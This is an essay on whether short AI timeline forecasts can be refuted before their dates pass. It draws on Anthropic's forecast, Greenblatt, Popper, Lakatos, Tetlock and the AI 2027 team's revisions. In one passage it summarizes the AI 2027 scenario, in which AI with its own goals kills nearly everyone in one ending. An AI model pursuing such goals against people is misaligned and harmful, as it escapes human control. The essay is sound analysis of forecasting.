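# Can Short AI Timeline Forecasts Be Proved Wrong Before Their Dates Pass?

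## What a timeline forecast claims and what counts as refuting it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it in different ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from mid-century toward the near term. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of the big AI laboratories, put AGI one to four years away. Forecasts that put a large share of their probability on the next few years are called short timelines. Critics often object that nothing could prove them wrong, because when a date passes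 the forecaster can always name a later one. Whether that objection is fair depends partly on what such a forecast claims, which is less obvious than a date suggests.

### A date in writing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful case because it put a date in writing. In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on their own through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a fuller definition that includes millions of copies working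 at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

Late 2026 is nearly over. What could a reader in December 2026 observe that would count against the forecast?

Nothing can contradict Anthropic's forecast of AGI by early 2027 outright yet, since early 2027 has not begun. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research charitably read "early 2027" as extending to the middle of the year. He would call the forecast clearly falsified if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, or the remote part of scientific research in most fields, or the vast majority of remote white-collar work. Even then, outsiders might have to wait for an answer, because Anthropic forecast that such systems would exist, and a company could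 keep one in-house for a while.

The wording of a forecast makes it harder to test than its dates do. The formal submission that Anthropic (2025) sent to the government on March 6 says powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027," which is weaker than "we expect." "We expect" suggests better than even odds, while "could emerge as soon as" suggests only that the date is possible, so an arrival in 2035 would be consistent with it. But the same submission says powerful AI "will be built during this Administration," which ends in January 2029. Anthropic therefore made at least three claims of different strength, and a critic and a defender can each pick the one that suits them. Amodei's January 2026 essay is also cautious, saying powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out.

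### A forecast as a spread of probability

Much of this confusion would go away if forecasters gave numbers. A complete timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. Each year gets a share of the probability, as do "much later" and "never," and the shares add up to 100%. Here is an example from an imaginary forecaster at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year | Chance that the year ends without it |
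|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% | 72% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% | 58% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% | 48% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% | 40% |
| 2032 | 6% | 66% | 34% |
| 2033 | 5% | 71% | 29% |
| 2034 | 4% | 75% | 25% |
| 2035 | 3% | 78% | 22% |
| After 2035, or never | 22% | | |

The most likely single year for AGI to arrive, the mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, falls around October 2030, since the cumulative probability is 42% at the start of 2030 and 52% at the end. The median is later than the mode because AGI can arrive very late but not before the forecast begins, which gives the distribution a long tail.

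How a forecast looks afterward depends heavily on which of the two dates the forecaster states publicly. The forecast window is the period between the making of a forecast and the date it names. If our forecaster tells a journalist "2028," the window lasts two years, and on New Year's Day 2029 the journalist will probably write that the prediction failed, even though the forecaster gave a 72% chance that the event would not happen by then. If the forecaster says "2030," the window lasts four years, and the chance of a miss is still close to 50%.

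One outcome cannot falsify a 50% forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date also gives it a 50% chance of not arriving, so neither result contradicts the claim. Greenblatt, who took Anthropic to mean roughly 50%, similarly argued that people shouldn't change their minds much over this one miss in isolation, because a calibrated forecaster (one whose 50% forecasts come true about half the time) will miss often. He added that the forecast's proponents should still admit the miss and update.

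In the table's last column, the probability that AGI has still not arrived never drops below 22%, so waiting until 2035 cannot refute this forecast. If another forecaster put 97% on arrival by the end of 2030, non-arrival by then would be strong evidence against that forecast. Forecasters can therefore make their forecasts harder to refute by putting more probability on later dates, but this makes the forecasts less informative.

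### Popper on improbable outcomes

Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory, ran into this problem with physics. He argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959) that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan contradicts it. Probability statements rule out nothing in this strict sense. A coin that lands heads half the time in the long run can still land heads twenty times in a row, though the chance of that is about one in a million.

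Popper accepted the logical point but would not expel statistical physics from science over it. He saw that physicists in practice treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis had forbidden them, and he made this a rule of method. Scientists may agree to count a large enough deviation as a refutation, provided they can reproduce it, since a result that nobody can repeat might be an accident. Such a refutation rests partly on logic and partly on a prior decision about how much improbability to tolerate.

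This rule applies only partly to AI timelines. If a forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date and it doesn't arrive, that outcome was far too likely to trigger the rule. The bigger difficulty is that Popper's probabilities, in that book, were frequencies in long series of events, and AGI will arrive for the first time only once. The nearest thing to a series is the forecaster's whole record. Twenty independent 50% forecasts that all miss are as strong evidence against the forecaster as twenty heads in a row are against a coin being fair, but one miss is as weak as evidence from a single toss. Nobody has such a record for AGI yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

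A timeline forecast can still be disconfirmed. Falsifying a claim means observing something it rules out, while disconfirming it means observing something that makes it less likely to be true. Disconfirmation can be weak, as the Anthropic case shows. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and the view he attributed to Anthropic gave it 50%. If it does not arrive by then, someone who had thought the two views equally credible should favor Greenblatt's by a bit less than two to one (94% to 50%). If it does arrive, they should favor Anthropic's by about eight to one (50% to 6%). A hit would be much stronger evidence than a miss because Greenblatt thought a hit very unlikely.

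### Failed forecasts and failed arguments

A forecast usually comes with an argument, and either can be wrong without the other. Anthropic's argument rests mainly on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, says that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for only another year or two. If the laws stop holding, the forecast date and the expectation that they would continue are both wrong, but the conditional statement is not refuted.

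Developers can also miss a forecast date by choosing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and argued for slowing down. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic has since moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which it will extend if it is unsatisfied with its progress on safety. The same report cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

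For a reader in December 2026, the faster progress makes arrival in early 2027 more likely than it looked in late 2025, when Greenblatt settled on 6%. The training delay makes it somewhat less likely, but is almost no evidence about whether the scaling argument is right. Any forecaster can blame a miss on something outside the argument, so one check is how much lateness the excuse explains. A six-week training delay can explain an arrival several weeks late, or perhaps a few months late if it causes other delays, but not one three years late.

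Forecasts can also come true for the wrong reason. Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough that pushed progress well above the existing trend. If that happened, Anthropic would be right about the date, but the result would lend little support to an argument from steady scaling.

Refuting one date also doesn't refute short timelines in general. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's date a 6% chance, but he thought AI at least as capable as Anthropic's "powerful AI" was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He would expect a miss in 2027 and would still be worried about the early 2030s.

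### The date depends on the milestone

The discussion so far has assumed an agreed milestone, but people often disagree about the milestone without noticing. The clearest evidence comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues summarize. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two milestones that a newspaper might easily report under the same headline. A survey the year before had put the medians at 2060 and 2164. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

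Even specialists define the same term inconsistently. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform humans at every task. In a later chapter, it is a system that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. AI could meet the second definition years before the first.

What counts as refuting a forecast also depends on the kind of event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people widely use it and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Anthropic's forecast concerned capability, so employment statistics don't test it.

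The usual remedy is to write resolution criteria, rules fixed in advance that decide whether a forecast came true. These help, but forecasting platforms need criteria that anyone can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this narrows the target. A forecast that is easy to settle may therefore cover less than what people care about. A narrower target is also easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. Forecasters on Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, had a median of about 2033 for AGI in early 2026. Part of the gap between that date and the survey date of 2047 may come from how the question is defined rather than from disagreement about AI.

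### Failing in time to matter

A forecast can be specific enough to be proved wrong, but only too late for the refutation to be useful. Anthropic published its date for powerful AI in the same recommendations that asked the US government for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 additional gigawatts of power dedicated to AI by 2027. An official weighing those requests in 2025 could not put off the decision until July 2027 to see whether powerful AI had arrived.

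Governments would like to know if a forecast is wrong before they reorganize their plans around it, but they need early warning even more if it is right. Sarma and colleagues note that if the one-to-four-year forecasts are correct, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. They advise governments to plan without waiting for agreement on the odds, as defense ministries do when they prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies, even ones they think unlikely.

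That makes the exact probability less important, but it still matters. Money and political attention are limited, so preparing for 2027 leaves less of both for preparing for 2047. Learning early which forecasts are going wrong helps people decide how to divide these resources. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had made hardly any predictions for the months leading up to March 2027, so he worked backward from that date to work out what 2026 would have to look like.

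## The charge that short-timeline forecasts survive every failure

One of the most direct versions of the charge appears in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members work on risks from AI. The author expects the AI investment boom to end in a crash and hopes this will make the movement reconsider its belief in imminent AGI, but fears that believers will find ways to learn nothing from it.

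The post gives an example of each of two evasions, reinterpreting a failed forecast and postponing it. The author accuses the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has made many wrong predictions, of searching for a reading on which each one was correct or "essentially correct." The example of postponement is Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, who keeps saying that self-driving cars are about a year away.

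Critics of short timelines describe several ways forecasters can avoid conceding that a forecast failed. The simplest is to name a later date. The post's author cites the AI 2027 scenario, whose authors pushed their dates back during 2025 (they have since brought them forward again), and the forecasting site Metaculus, where the typical AGI date slipped from 2030 to 2033 that year. Forecasters can also redefine the milestone so that something already built counts as AGI. Or they can narrow the claim, as the author says Amodei did when he defended a prediction about AI-written code by saying it was true inside Anthropic and some of its customers.

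Finally, they can blame something outside the forecast. The post's example starts from *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI models were "hobbled" and that fairly simple fixes would reveal much greater abilities. According to the post, it would take only one more step to claim that companies had left their models hobbled for safety and that AGI would otherwise have arrived on time. This was a guess about what people would say after a crash that had not happened. Anthropic's training delay has since made a version of this excuse available, but only for forecasts that miss by a short time.

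### Musk's self-driving dates

According to the post, Musk has promised every year since around 2018 that full autonomy, or something close to it, would arrive within about a year. His public statements mostly support this, though the predictions began earlier, and he missed all five of the deadlines below. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. At an investor event in April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In July 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla would complete the basic functions of full autonomy that year. On earnings calls in January 2021 and January 2022 he predicted that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more safely than people by the end of the year.

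These five forecasts make a bad record, even though their milestones differ (a demonstration drive is much easier than a million robotaxis). If Musk had given each a 50% chance and the errors were independent, he would miss all five about one time in 32. At 90% each, that would happen about one time in 100,000. The errors weren't independent, since one mistaken idea of how hard driving is probably caused them all, but he should have revised that idea after the second or third miss.

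The post's author doesn't object to moving a date as such, and admits having no easy way to tell when a reasonable adjustment becomes the same mistake repeated. The author suggests treating repeated delays as a reason to rethink the question from scratch, even if the answer comes out the same. Musk's record suggests a more specific test, which is whether the new forecast differs from the old one in anything but the date. Someone who has learned from a miss should be less confident, allow more time, or have a new reason for the new date. Musk's confidence hardly fell between 2019 and 2022, and he kept giving himself about a year.

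Not all AI forecasters fail this test. Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved about three years later in one year, so the expected wait grew. The post's author calculates that if this trend continued, the forecast date would be 2057 by 2033, but agrees in a footnote that this reasoning is ridiculous.

### How experts explained away their failures

The best evidence that people protect their forecasts in this way comes from politics. According to a review quoted in *the dismal performance* (2010), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions over about two decades from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They rated the probability of several possible outcomes, such as a governing party losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Most questions covered the next one, three or five years.

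Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins writes in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that the experts barely beat giving every outcome the same probability, though they did much better than a group of undergraduates. Tetlock and his colleagues wrote in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

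Tetlock's 1999 article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, catalogued the excuses experts made when their forecasts failed. He concluded that, whether or not any one excuse was defensible, together they made experts learn slowly and rarely change their minds. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the chapter on this subject in his later book lists the excuses that the timing was off, that the predicted event almost happened, and that the forecaster was unlucky.

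Tetlock checked some of these excuses. Experts who missed often said the event had nearly happened, but almost none of them made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had nearly come true. Others said they had made the right mistake, since it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for this, and the worst forecasters still didn't catch up. People who warn about AI may be tempted by the same defense, which may be a good argument for preparing early but doesn't make the date they gave any more accurate.

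Tetlock also measured how much people changed their minds. He sorted the experts into "hedgehogs," who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes," who piece together many small ones. Before the outcome was known, he asked the experts how likely it would be if their view was right and how likely if it was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives how much each expert should change their mind.

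Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a regime is stable, and gives a coup a 10% chance if it is stable and a 50% chance if it is not. If there is a coup, the expert's confidence that the regime was stable should fall from 80% to about 44%. When results surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the required change in confidence and hedgehogs about 19%. After this coup, a typical fox's confidence would fall to 59% and a typical hedgehog's to 73%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

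Nobody can do this calculation for most AI forecasters, because they haven't said in advance how likely a miss would be if they were right and how likely it would be if they were wrong. Greenblatt's comparison of his own forecast with Anthropic's is unusual because it includes both numbers, though he had to supply Anthropic's himself.

The excuse that a forecast was only mistimed is harder to dismiss. Some of Tetlock's experts complained that his questions covered too short a period for the big trends to show. Collins reports Tetlock's reply that these experts came from opposed ideological camps, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. That reply doesn't work for AI, because the forecasters who ask for more time all expect the same event. Many critics expect it too. The forum post's author accepts that AGI will probably exist eventually, but thinks it isn't close.

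"Only off on timing" is a much weaker defense for a short-timeline forecaster than it was for Tetlock's experts. An expert who predicted that a country would break up within five years could still claim some insight if it broke up in the eighth. But the claim that AGI will arrive at some point isn't distinctive, so a short-timeline forecaster who got the date wrong was wrong about most of what distinguished the forecast from others.

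Longer horizons don't generally give experts an edge over generalists. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited questions first asked in 1988 and 1997, with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. Experts beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. As horizons lengthened, accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no edge in shorter-range forecasts.

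### Progressive and degenerating programs

Adjusting a theory to explain a failed prediction is sometimes good science. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had made refutation too simple, since scientists rarely drop a theory over one failure and are often right to keep it. He proposed judging a whole research program over time. A program has a hard core of claims that its followers agree not to give up, and a protective belt of supporting assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The program is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only account for what has already gone wrong.

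When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, for example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune where he had told them to look. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody confirmed it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier defended Newton's laws in the same way both times, and only later observations showed which adjustment was a good one.

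By this standard, postponing a forecast date for AGI is acceptable if the reason for the delay also predicts something people can check. A forecaster who says AI agents are learning to handle long projects more slowly than expected should be able to say what those agents will and won't manage next year.

In a 2026 essay, the independent researcher Longmire used Lakatos's philosophy of science to argue that the definition of AGI has shrunk every time AI has disappointed. (Longmire submitted the essay to LessWrong, a forum known for debating AI risk, which rejected it under its rule against AI-assisted writing.) In Longmire's account, AGI meant human-level intelligence across cognitive domains until about 2020. Chatbots then passed informal versions of the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but they couldn't plan, so researchers replaced the test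 with graded levels of ability. Longmire considers this step legitimate because it led to measurable predictions. Longmire says that in 2024, after companies had struggled to make AI useful, OpenAI redefined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2026, some academics were arguing in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived.

OpenAI was using that definition by 2018, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites it from that year, so it can't have been a response to disappointments in 2024. The definitions also come from separate sources (Google DeepMind's researchers, OpenAI, an investment firm and a group of academics), but Lakatos's test applies to people who share a hard core and adjust their own assumptions. To show degeneration, Longmire would need cases in which the same forecasters weakened their own milestone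 after missing it.

The essay's main technical evidence has also held up badly. Longmire took leading models' scores of around 1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in a model's training, as confirmation that AI couldn't generalize to new problems. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted the test's makers as reporting a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Longmire had named agents as the optimists' best hope of recovery and given them a 20–25% chance of a real surprise within two years, and this result looks like at least part of one.

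Longmire could answer that puzzles stop being new once developers have trained for them, which may be true. But that answer would also adjust a protective belt, and Longmire would need to predict which future tests AI will keep failing. Longmire applies the standard to both sides, warning that the skeptics' position is also degenerating if they can't say what would change their minds.

### "Conspiracy theory" and "deep hype"

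Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article in MIT Technology Review, compares belief in AGI with conspiracy theories, which are flexible enough to survive when things don't go as planned. He writes that "deadlines come and go with a shrug." His example is OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, which disappointed many enthusiasts. In his view, they could have taken it as evidence that AGI was out of reach, at least with this kind of model. Instead, they moved their dates back.

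That example is weaker than it looks, because one disappointing product is modest evidence about what AI can ever do, and pushing a forecast back a little is a reasonable response. Heaven himself says that AGI isn't exactly a conspiracy theory and allows that the believers may be right. He also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who thinks AGI may be about five years away and says the charge of faith is "completely backwards," because the skeptics are denying the obvious.

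The more damaging part of the article is a remark about motives from a senior executive at an AI company, whom Heaven doesn't name. The executive said that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit from top trading firms if it were any further off, and there would be no point if it were any closer. If companies choose dates this way, outsiders can learn very little about AI from those dates. But we can't tell from one anonymous remark how common the practice is.

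Belsunces Gonçalves makes the argument about motives more systematically. Ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise in the present and investors keep paying. Its vagueness helps it survive, because people can always find a new purpose for a technology that might do anything, whereas a treatment with one purpose, such as insulin, either works or fails.

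Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI's promoters describe it as imminent when they want investment or light regulation and as distant when someone might hold them to account. The paper's evidence is a list of dates. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of superintelligence within "a few thousand days," and Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

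The list quotes four people on different milestones, so it shows disagreement more than it shows anyone moving a date. Legg's date of 2028 hasn't passed yet, 15 years after he named it. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates with funding rounds.

### Bad faith and bad logic

Critics make two accusations that need different evidence. The first is that companies and their leaders give dates they don't believe because the dates bring in money, staff or influence. Private forecasts that differ from public ones would be strong evidence for this, as would dates that move just before fundraising. But if company leaders and forecasters with nothing to sell moved their dates by similar amounts at similar times, news about AI would probably explain the changes better than money does.

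The other accusation is that short-timeline forecasters hold their view in such a way that no result could change it. This doesn't require dishonesty, since Tetlock's hedgehogs seem to have believed their own excuses. To test the accusation against a particular forecaster, a critic needs a statement the forecaster made before a miss about what would count against the view, and a record of their probabilities before and after the miss.

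The claim that these forecasts survive every failure is too strong if taken literally. When Metaculus's median moved from 2030 to 2033, its forecasters now thought AGI by 2030 was less likely than they had before, so the earlier forecast didn't survive. The broader belief that AGI is fairly near did survive, because it is compatible with many dates. The critics have a stronger case when they say that forecasters rarely state in advance how much a missed date would weaken that belief.

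Some critics are open to the same complaint. The forum post confidently claims that there is a bubble but says it might pop in six months, in three years, or at some other time. Another post on the same forum, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), runs a much greater risk of being proved wrong. It says there is essentially no chance of AGI within seven years, a claim that AGI in 2030 would refute.

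Tetlock and Karvetski propose a way to get the missing evidence. Opposing schools would negotiate in advance how much each result should change each school's views, then publish scorecards, named after Lakatos, showing who had kept to the agreement.

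## The forecasters' defense that their forecasts can fail

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has gone further than most short-timeline forecasters to make its claims checkable. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program, does much of its modeling. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years in a dated story. In the story, AI takes over the programming at a leading American company early in 2027 and speeds up research on its own successors. Within about a year it is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, AI with goals of its own kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and its AI probably turns out safe.

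Many readers took this as a prediction that would be right or wrong once 2027 was over. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they were never confident of that year. It was the most likely year in their forecast, but when a forecast has a long tail, the most likely year usually passes without the event. Lifland recalled that after Kokotajlo moved his dates back in late 2025, he still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

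They also don't accept that changing a date is an evasion. If every revision went the same way, a reader could predict the next one, and the forecaster should already have made it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" One reason they gave was that Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Anyone can compare Kokotajlo's estimate with METR's data.

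Another reason is harder to check. The group forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder (AC), AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo had assumed that AC would require AI that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take people three years. He cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He may be right, but critics have no data to test his judgment against.

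### Predictions that others can check

The AI 2027 team wrote that by "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" they would let people work out years later who had been right. Team members Lifland and Kokotajlo graded some of the predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Some critics published rival predictions, as the team had hoped. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, thought the scenario was "way off" and offered alternatives, since claiming at Christmas 2027 to have been right wouldn't count otherwise. Lifland was disappointed that there weren't more good alternative scenarios. Without them, a grade of 65% shows that the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but not whether the critics' expectations were more accurate.

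A specific story is more useful to argue with than a vague one but less likely to be true, Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview. The AI 2027 team had to give its fictional AI some goal, for instance, and chose one that Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The team also couldn't just pick the likeliest event each month, because the resulting story would be too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any month, that story leaves it out, even though there is about a 52% chance that it happens at least once over two years.

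This makes it hard to say which failures count against the forecast. A wrong guess about the AI's goals is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, but the team could also excuse a wrong guess that does matter by calling it an illustration. The numerical predictions are better tests because the team can't easily dismiss them that way.

Even a correct prediction may be weak evidence for a forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, praised the scenario's vividness but dismissed it as scientific analysis. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he nevertheless accepted its passage about unreliable AI agents in mid-2025, though he said that each later passage was less likely. Because both sides expected unreliable agents, their appearance did not support one side over the other.

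### Errors in the published model

Alongside the scenario, the group published the model and numbers behind its dates, and outsiders found mistakes. Lifland credits Peter Johnson, who pointed out problems privately or in passing, and the blogger titotal, who wrote a long critique. Lifland thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of forecasting but accepted several of the technical points. In July 2025 he moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

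This is the best evidence for the group's defense, because critics found errors in the reasoning and the date moved. Critics can't find such errors when a company executive only names a year in an interview.

But the model also rests on an assumption about growth that nobody can yet correct. It extrapolates METR's time horizon, and the result depends heavily on whether the horizon grows exponentially, with each doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last. In the first model, Lifland gave each a 45% probability and slower growth 10%. In the newer one, he gives superexponential growth about 90%, with a wide range for how strong the effect is.

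A simplified calculation shows why the strength matters. Suppose the time horizon doubles in four months now and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to only 40 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. If each doubling takes 5% less time, they add up to 80 months, and if each takes 1% less, to 400 months, or about 33 years. Yet after five doublings, which take about a year and a half, the 10% and 5% versions are less than two months apart. (Lifland's model counts computing power and better algorithms instead of months, which changes the numbers but not the problem.)

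Lifland set this parameter mainly by intuition. He thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data, but said his belief that growth would eventually speed up was "not really sensitive to the past data."

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses." Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and different assumptions about superexponential growth can produce vastly different dates. They therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

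### The dispute over 2027

In December 2025 the group released its new model, which gave later dates. The Irish Examiner reprinted a Guardian story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story said Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom." According to the technology site TechCentral.ie, he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027," and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

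The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and objected that some of them made the team sound sure about 2027. According to Inc's headline, Kokotajlo predicted the end of humanity in 2027, but in the scenario people die in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

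The main complaint was that newspapers had compared the old modal date with new figures that were medians or close to them. Since the median falls later than the mode in these forecasts, a forecast can appear to have moved later when nobody has changed their mind. The imaginary forecaster with a mode of 2028 and a median in late 2030 would seem to have pushed the date back by more than two years if a journalist quoted the mode one month and the median the next.

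Some articles also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. The project's website showed the results of Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland says a label next to the graphs made this clear. Lifland's median for AC was around 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029, so "the early 2030s" was roughly right for Lifland but wrong for Kokotajlo.

Comparing medians with medians still shows that the forecasts moved later. The group defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Measuring from Kokotajlo's old mode instead of his old median made his delay look like about three and a half years instead of about two and a half. The newspapers were right that he had moved his date back, and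 most of the delay they reported was real.

The team accepted part of the blame, saying it had not reported its new mode or its old medians "very prominently." It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

The old medians were public, though not where most readers would look. On the day the scenario came out, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten its drafts to make them more readable, published *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated." He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, but they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would be annoying. Other team members had later medians. The scenario's own page had no note about modes and medians until November 2025, more than seven months after publication but before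 the new model came out.

The title encouraged the misreading, and Lifland agrees that it was one reason people focused on 2027 more than the team had expected. In the introduction, the team calls the scenario its "best guess," while Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario," meaning that things would probably go slower. Someone who read only the introduction would naturally think the team expected AGI in 2027. The team worried about seeming overconfident, and Lifland says this was one reason for writing two endings. But both endings follow from the same events in 2027, so they show uncertainty about whether people survive and very little about when AGI arrives.

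The articles that ignored a label or a note on the page are still at fault. But "2027" was the first thing readers learned about the forecast, and the team chose it knowing that its lead author already thought AGI was more likely to arrive after that year.

### Coffee and other false alarms

Some critics point to other people's failed warnings instead of the group's own dates. They argue that people once feared coffee, the fears came to nothing, and so we needn't fear AI. According to algon33 in *the doomers were right*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has made this comparison.

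Alexander attacked this argument in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he called the scare a "coffeepocalypse." He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. The same reasoning would show that AI is a fish, because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then noticed that his own side argues in much the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That shows experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is possible.

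Alexander argued that such examples could support a rule of thumb only if critics showed that needless panics are more common than warnings people wrongly ignored, such as those about tobacco and leaded gasoline. He doubted that anyone had done this or could.

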